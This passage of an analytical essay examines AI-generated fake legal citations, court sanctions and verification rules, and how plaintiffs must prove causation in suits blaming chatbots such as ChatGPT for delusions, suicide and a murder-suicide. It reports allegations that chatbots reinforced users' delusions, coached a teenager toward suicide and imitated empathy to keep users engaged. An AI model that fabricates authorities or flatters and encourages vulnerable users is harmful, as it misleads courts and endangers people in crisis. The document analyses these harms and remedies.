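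Courts could largely avoid this uncertainty by checking a random sample of 2,000 filings each quarter. If 1% contained an invented case, the sample would include about 20 of them, enough to estimate the true rate at between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. Publicity would not distort the result, because the count would not depend on complaints. The sample would not show which filings used AI, but a court mainly needs to know how many contain false citations.

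Software could do most of the citation checking. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested how well checking systems caught them. An AI agent based on GPT-5, which could search legal databases, caught every invented case and 84% of misrepresented ones. It caught only 18.2% of wrong page references, mainly because free databases often omit the official page numbers.

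### How often the tools invent law

The best-known error rates are out of date. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions about federal court cases and Llama 2 on 88%. A 2025 article found rates of 17% to 33% for LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research tools that search legal databases before answering. The article counted both wrong answers and answers whose sources did not support them, so these are not rates of invented citations. Both companies have since changed their products.

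Liu and colleagues measured invented citations more directly. They gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to each of eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The models improved substantially between GPT-3.5 and the early versions of GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong, significantly more than the best earlier models. The drafts averaged about ten citations each, so if errors are independent, about half of drafts at that error rate would contain at least one wrong citation, compared with about one in a hundred at an error rate of 0.1%.

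Some newer models may be close to that lower rate. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai law benchmark from November, tested 33 models on citing statutes from memory. The rate of invented citations was at or near 0% for all 13 proprietary models, 11.1% for one open model with extra legal training, and 14.9% for the model it was based on. A country has far fewer statutes than court decisions, so the results may not carry over to American precedents. They are still a good reason not to assume that a tool is accurate just because it has legal training.

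Better models may also make errors harder to notice. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in place. The number of fake cases in a database could fall while errors like this became more common.

### Wasted time, damaged clients and false judgments

If each of the 367 federal incidents in 2025 took courts and opponents 20 hours, the total would be 7,340 hours, or about four people working full time for a year. Extra checks prompted by distrust could take much more time. Spending 15 minutes on them in each of the 247,000 civil cases would take about 62,000 hours, or 34 people working full time for a year, even if most of the checks found nothing.

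A lawyer's false citations can harm the client. In *State v. Smith*, the court removed the fictitious precedents and the arguments that depended on them from the brief. Charlotin's January 2026 entries include two Israeli cases. In one, a court dismissed a claim after a lawyer cited an invented case, and in the other, the court refused to award the winning side its legal costs. People who represent themselves can lose their cases too. Pfefferkorn points out that lawyers have made these errors in criminal prosecutions and in cases about ending parental rights, where bad representation can do far more damage than a fine.

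The most serious harm occurs when a judge relies on false law and nobody notices. The appeal judges in the *Shahid* divorce case noticed. A California appeal court also noticed in May 2026 and reversed the judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras*, where the database lists both a lawyer and a judge as responsible for the invented law. But many people cannot afford an appeal. A Texas lawyer quoted in Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* expects more trial judges to adopt fake citations from orders that lawyers draft for them.

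An audit could show how often judgments cite invented cases. If software checked the citations in 1,000 randomly chosen judgments and found no invented cases, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. Without an audit, the most damaging errors are the least likely to enter any database.

### From *Mata* to verification rules

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges named in the fake decisions. He did not need to know how common such errors were, because he had the false decisions and the lawyers had continued to defend them. Other judges responded with *standing orders*, which apply to every case before a particular judge. Some required lawyers to disclose AI use, and others required them to certify that a person had checked the text.

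The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a similar rule for all filings. It received 13 public comments, many of which argued that lawyers already had a duty to be accurate, and decided in 2024 not to adopt the rule. That was reasonable on the evidence. Charlotin's database now contains only 18 American cases involving lawyers from 2023 and 2024 combined.

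In February 2026, the court returned to the subject in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) describes a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer who wrote it was appealing a penalty that another lawyer at her firm had received for not investigating a client's claims. When the court asked for an explanation, she blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges searched several legal databases for the quotations without finding them, and fined her $2,500.

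The court had strong evidence for the fine, which rested on her own brief and her evasive answers. It had weaker evidence for its broader statement that the problem was "getting worse—not better", which relied partly on the 239 cases involving American lawyers that Charlotin had identified by then. A rising count could reflect more use of chatbots and more checking rather than more errors. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The two views are compatible because incidents can increase quickly and still be a small fraction of all filings.

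The judges in *Fletcher* considered their existing powers sufficient and did not create a new rule. But in May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's court rules to require filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". UNC Law Library infers that the burden on court staff prompted the change. The requirement is easier to justify than a ban on AI, because it applies to every false citation, whatever its source, and adds almost no work for a careful lawyer. Under the threshold formula, a rule that adds so little work needs little evidence to justify it.

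### Have sanctions reduced the errors?

An Indiana federal judge wrote in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Penalties then rose. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that an Oregon lawyer was ordered to pay $109,700, possibly a record. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Yet Charlotin had told OPB in spring 2026 that the number of cases was still increasing, and that ten had come from ten different courts on a single day.

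This does not prove that sanctions failed, since there might have been even more errors without them. A decline in late 2026 would not prove that they worked either, because the models improved over the same period. A better test would be to check random samples of filings from Florida and similar states, before and after Florida's new rule. If false citations fell only in Florida, much of the decline would be due to the rule. Counting court decisions would not work, because a rule that makes judges more alert could increase the count while reducing the errors.

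There are good reasons to expect sanctions to have a limited effect. The median amount in Vaquill's count is $3,000, and most entries involving lawyers record no payment. If a lawyer had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, and courts fined everyone they caught $3,000, the expected fine would be $300, which may be less than she charges for an hour. The damage to her reputation could be much greater, but courts are inconsistent about imposing sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which two judges declined to impose them although a third thought them appropriate.

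Courts also punish dishonesty more than the original mistake. The Fifth Circuit said it would probably have been more lenient in *Fletcher* if the lawyer had been forthcoming, and the Ninth Circuit made a similar point. This gives lawyers a strong reason to admit an error promptly but less reason to check beforehand, especially if they do not realise the tool can be wrong.

### Should tool makers share the responsibility?

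The argument for relying on existing duties is that the person who signs a filing can check it and knows which precedents matter to her case. If tool makers were liable instead, some lawyers might check less. Unlike a rule about AI, the Fifth Circuit's position also covers carelessness that doesn't involve AI.

This argument is persuasive when applied to lawyers but much weaker for the self-represented people in about 60% of American entries, who have no legal training and often no subscription to a legal database. Courts can penalise them for false citations too. Liu and colleagues contrast the United States with Canada, where a free database covers most court decisions and courts can reasonably expect everyone to check that a case exists.

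Even trained lawyers can misunderstand what a product does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who explained false citations across eight filings by saying she thought her AI tool was connected to Westlaw and checked citations itself. The tool was not connected to Westlaw. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin compared legal technology companies' past and present marketing and thinks most made exaggerated claims about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly. Lawyers should not rely on advertisements, but a company that exaggerates its product's accuracy makes that mistake more likely.

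Tool makers can also prevent errors for all their users at once. Liu and colleagues want them to build citation checks into free products, send difficult legal questions to stronger models, and have weak models decline such questions. A chatbot could look up each case before showing it and mark those it cannot find. It should not delete them automatically, because free databases are incomplete and some of the missing cases would be real.

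The best arrangement is to keep the signer's duty and add two modest requirements for companies whose products draft legal documents: to check whether cited cases exist, and to publish error rates on a common test. Neither depends on tracing a fake citation to the tool that produced it, which courts usually cannot do. The checks would help self-represented people most, since a warning would reach them before they filed.

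## What courts require before they award damages

Someone who sues a chatbot company for damages over her psychosis has to prove that the chatbot caused it. In most civil cases, that means showing that the claim is more likely than not to be true, a probability above 50%. By contrast, a judge can punish a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case without knowing which program generated it.

The threshold formula gives the same 50% if making a blameless company pay is as bad as leaving an injured person without compensation. A regulator can act on a much lower probability because she can choose a mild measure, such as a warning. A court usually has no mild option because the company pays for either the whole injury or none of it.

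A claimant who blames a chatbot for her psychosis usually has to prove both general causation (that chatbots can cause psychosis) and specific causation (that one caused hers). Doctors who testify about a patient often list the plausible causes of her illness and rule them out one by one. This method works only if the chatbot belongs on the list, so the claimant first needs evidence of general causation. Suppose jurors think it 70% likely that chatbots can cause psychosis and, if they can, 60% likely that one caused hers. The probability that the chatbot made her ill is then only 42%, although each estimate is above 50%.

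### Why some courts look for a doubled risk

Statistics about a group can be turned into a probability for one of its members. If the rate of illness among unexposed people is 1 and the rate among exposed people is RR (the relative risk), the exposure accounts for RR − 1 of the exposed cases. Its share of them is:

*(RR − 1) ÷ RR*

| Relative risk | Share of exposed cases due to the exposure |
|---|---|
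| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2.0 | 50% |
| 3.0 | 67% |
| 10.0 | 90% |

If nothing else distinguishes one patient from another, this share is also the probability that the exposure caused a given patient's illness. It exceeds 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court used this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. The families lost partly because none of their experts claimed that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The Texas Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the same drug two years later.

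For a diffuse harm, this standard can make companies pay for none of the cases or all of them. In the earlier example of 500 million users, there are 133,000 coincidental cases of psychosis a year and the relative risk is 1.1. The chatbots cause 13,300 of the 146,300 cases, but each patient can show only a 9% probability that a chatbot caused theirs. If the patients all relied on statistics alone, they would all lose, and the companies would pay nothing for the 13,300 cases. At a relative risk of 2.1, the patients would all win, and the companies would also pay for the 133,000 cases they did not cause.

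### Objections to the rule

An average relative risk may be wrong for the plaintiff. In the earlier example of a sixfold risk confined to the heaviest 2% of users, the average relative risk is only 1.1, but the share of harm attributable to the chatbot among heavy users is 83%. A heavy user could win or lose depending on whether her expert uses the risk for all users or for heavy users. Studies rarely divide people finely enough to show which risk applies to her.

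Evidence about the individual plaintiff can also change the probability that the chatbot caused her illness. If the relative risk is 1.5, the odds start at 1 to 2. Suppose her chat log has a feature, such as the chatbot introducing the delusion itself, that is three times as common among people whom chatbots made ill as among people who would have become ill anyway. The odds then rise to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. But no one has measured how common such features are in either group.

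The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected that the formula can miss people who would have fallen ill anyway, but later. If a chatbot brought every case of psychosis forward by a year and caused no others, the relative risk would soon settle at about 1 and the calculated share of cases due to the chatbot at about zero, even though the chatbot had harmed every patient.

The rule still has a sensible basis. If a claimant's only evidence is a relative risk of 1.5, the company probably did not cause her illness, and compensating everyone in her position would make the company pay for three times the harm it caused. But it is a mistake for a judge to use the rule to exclude all other evidence. The New Jersey Supreme Court took a better approach in the asbestos case *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), treating a relative risk of 2 as one piece of evidence rather than a requirement.

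### A different question for investors

Courts can require much less evidence when the claim is about what a company concealed. Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a cold remedy, and gave investors optimistic sales forecasts after hearing from doctors about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. Shareholders sued when news of the problem reduced the share price. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not have mattered to investors.

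The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011). It pointed out that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might too. Companies do not have to disclose every report, because the court also considered who made the reports and what they contained. The ruling let the shareholders' case continue, but it did not decide whether Zicam damages the sense of smell and would not have entitled a patient to damages.

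Credible reports of delusions could matter legally to a publicly traded chatbot company long before any user can prove an injury. If the company tells investors, despite such reports, that its product has no known psychiatric risks, those investors may have a claim even if later studies find that the chatbot doesn't cause delusions.

### The chatbot cases so far

As of early December 2026, no judge or jury in any reported case had found that a chatbot caused someone's delusions or suicide. Most rulings had been about whether and where the cases could go ahead.

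The best-known early case was Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss it and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects its chatbots, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Garcia did not yet have to prove hers. Her own lawyers at Tech Justice Law described only what they had "sufficiently alleged".

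In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlements are poor evidence of whether the chatbots caused the harm.

Most of the later suits are against OpenAI. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped 12 of them for joint handling. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the first eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and living users brought the other three. Joint handling could let the court examine general causation once, but the court would still have to decide specific causation for each person.

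The number of suits has grown quickly. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect the number to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Google also faces one. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) describes a claim by North Carolina parents whose 13-year-old daughter had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with Google's chatbot. Like news reports, lawsuits are a selective sample.

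In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide. OpenAI answered in its filing that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, quoted by ThePrint, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI had blamed the boy for breaking its terms of use.

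Two other suits arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had been talking with ChatGPT for months, killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that the chatbot confirmed his belief that she was trying to kill him. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause the estate's case because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. The judge refused, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* explains his reasoning that ChatGPT might have caused one death but not the other. Specific causation therefore has to be proved for each injury, even when the injuries followed the same conversations.

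In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI's defence is about duty as well as cause. The company says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### What the plaintiffs have to connect

The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges, under both strict liability and negligence, that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, but she still has to prove that the defect caused the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that strict liability may not apply because courts have usually treated software as a service, and predicts that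 the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation.

In a design case, the right comparison is with the same chatbot without the defect. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o imitated empathy with phrases such as "I understand" to keep users engaged. To prove that this design caused an injury, the plaintiff must show that a less ingratiating version would probably have prevented it. A trial comparing the two versions might show this, but a study comparing ChatGPT users with non-users would not.

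Plaintiffs in California usually have to show that the product was a *substantial factor* in the harm, which means more than a trivial one, but it need not be the only cause. They can also recover damages for the worsening of an illness they already had. This matters in cases like the one in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, where the plaintiff had bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions. Claims like his may be easier to prove than claims by people who had been well, because there is better evidence that chatbots worsen delusions than that they start them. The damages should be smaller, though, because they cover only the additional harm.

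Suicide creates a further obstacle because American courts have traditionally treated it as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. They have made exceptions, for instance when the defendant's conduct left the person unable to control the impulse.

The closest verdict so far concerns social media. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a jury awarded compensatory and punitive damages against Meta and Google over the design of Instagram and YouTube, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) by Hilbert, a communication researcher at the University of California. Jurors can therefore find that a digital product harmed someone's mental health even when there are other possible causes. In later cases, the two sides disagree over how much jurors should hear about such causes, including alleged violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens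 Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

Hilbert goes further and considers it settled that AI systems cause harm the law should recognise. That is fair for AI in general, but part of his evidence is OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, which cannot show that ChatGPT caused those signs. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, compares AI with tobacco, and the comparison has the same weakness. Roughly 90% of smokers' lung cancers were due to smoking, but nobody has a comparable figure for chatbots.

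### Suits by the states

State governments may not need such a figure. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

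To obtain penalties or a court order over deceptive claims, a state must show that the company's statements were false or misleading, but it usually does not have to prove that they injured a particular person. As in *Matrixx*, the company's internal reports could matter even if they are too weak to establish causation. These suits therefore work better than individual claims for diffuse harms, but a penalty paid to a state does not necessarily compensate anyone who became ill.

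### What chat logs can prove

A complete log can settle disputes about what the chatbot wrote, when, in which version, and whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea. Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count alone proves little, because a boy interested in Greek philosophy might have kept returning to those words himself, but the order of the messages could show whether he did.

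Logs can also help prove what the company could have known. If its software flagged a conversation and nobody responded, that is relevant to negligence even if the log does not establish what caused the harm.

A chat log records only the conversation, so it cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. In *Raine*, both sides can use the same log. A hundred suggestions to seek help do not make up for one message that assists a suicide, but that message alone does not prove that the boy would otherwise have lived.

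The problem is worse when plaintiffs have only some of the conversations. The complaint on behalf of Soelberg's mother relies on those he had posted on social media, which may not be typical of the rest. Courts can order a company to produce the full record, if the company has kept it. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI about a week to hand an alleged stalker's chat logs to the woman who was suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

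### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised product liability directive makes some of this proof easier. It covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. People can claim for medically recognised damage to psychological health, so psychosis could qualify. They do not have to prove that the company was careless.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive helps in three ways:

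- *Disclosure.* Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- *Typical harm.* If she has established a defect and her injury is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
- *Excessive difficulty.* If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

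The company can rebut each presumption. The last one may make little difference in countries where "more likely than not" is already the standard. It could matter greatly in Germany, where a judge normally has to be fully convinced that the product caused the injury.

The best argument for the directive is that the developer has the logs, test results and experts, while the patient has almost none of these. Disclosure corrects that imbalance without assuming that the chatbot was to blame. The presumption about typical harm is less useful for delusions, because a court would first have to know that psychosis is a typical result of using an excessively agreeable chatbot, which again raises the question of general causation.

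Companies can object that they should not have to pay damages just because a case is complex. A psychosis may be hard to explain because several causes contributed to it, even if the developer is hiding nothing. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets and other users' conversations, though courts must limit it to what is necessary and proportionate.

It is also unclear whether the directive covers a chatbot's words. Its introductory text says that information is not a product, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer may argue that a chatbot's answers are information too. A patient can reply that she is complaining about software that kept agreeing with her, not about one inaccurate sentence.

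### Shifting the burden or sharing the loss

Legislators could go further and make the developer prove that its chatbot did not cause the illness. The EU considered a separate AI liability directive with its own presumptions, but never adopted it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes both proposals as part of a move towards stricter liability for high-risk AI, because victims struggle to obtain evidence about opaque systems.

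Reversing the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, because the side that bears the burden then loses. That would give developers a strong reason to pay for good studies. If a study found a relative risk of 1.5, the developer could use it to show that the chatbot probably did not cause a typical patient's illness. Without such a study, it might have to pay damages for thousands of illnesses that the chatbot did not cause. A fairer rule would shift the burden only when a developer had destroyed logs or refused to measure the harm.

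American courts have shifted the burden of proof to defendants, but usually to settle which of them caused an injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the plaintiff, who could not tell whose shot hit him, so the court required each hunter to prove that it was not his. A shot had clearly caused that injury, whereas with delusions the doubt is usually whether any chatbot caused the illness.

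Another possibility is *proportional liability*, under which a company pays each patient according to the probability that it caused her illness. With a relative risk of 1.1 and a loss of $110,000 per patient, each of the 146,300 patients would receive $10,000. The total of about $1.5 billion equals the loss of the 13,300 people whom chatbots made ill, a match that the 50% rule cannot achieve here.

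Under this method, most of the money goes to people the chatbot did not harm, while those it did harm receive a small fraction of their loss. Legal costs could easily exceed $10,000 a case. The method also needs a reliable estimate of the relative risk, because estimating it at 1.2 when it is actually 1.1 would almost double the payments.

### No-fault funds

A compensation fund can avoid most of the legal costs. The US Congress created one for vaccine injuries in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose pays for it, and people must generally apply to the fund before suing a manufacturer. An official table lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must begin. If a claimant's injury fits the table, the fund presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Claimants with other injuries must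 show that the vaccine more likely than not caused them.

"No-fault" therefore means that claimants don't have to prove carelessness. Causation still matters. For example, the fund's judges rejected the test cases for about 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism. But most payments come from settlements in which the government has not conceded causation, so the number of awards is a poor measure of how many people vaccines have injured.

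The vaccine table would be hard to copy for chatbots. A vaccination has a date, and some reactions follow within hours or days, whereas people use chatbots for months and it is often hard to tell when their symptoms began. If a table covered every user who developed psychosis, and the relative risk were 1.1, about 11 users would be paid for each illness that chatbots caused.

A narrower table would work much better if the harm is concentrated. In the example of the heaviest 2% of users, about 16,000 become ill each year, and chatbots cause 13,300 of those illnesses. Paying all 16,000 patients $100,000 each would cost $1.6 billion a year, or about $3.20 per chatbot user, and about five in six payments would go to people whose illness a chatbot caused. But nobody knows whether the risk is concentrated in this way, and patients would have to disclose their hours of use and perhaps their conversations.

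Tran asks whether public money should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. A levy on developers would largely answer this concern. It would also protect claimants when a company runs out of money, which is a real danger. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026.

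A flat levy would weaken the incentive to make chatbots safer, because a careful developer would pay as much per user as a careless one. The levy could instead rise with the rate of harm that an outside auditor measures for each product. Patients should also keep the right to sue a company that concealed a danger, since a fund that settles claims quietly might never obtain the internal documents that a company can be forced to hand over in a lawsuit.
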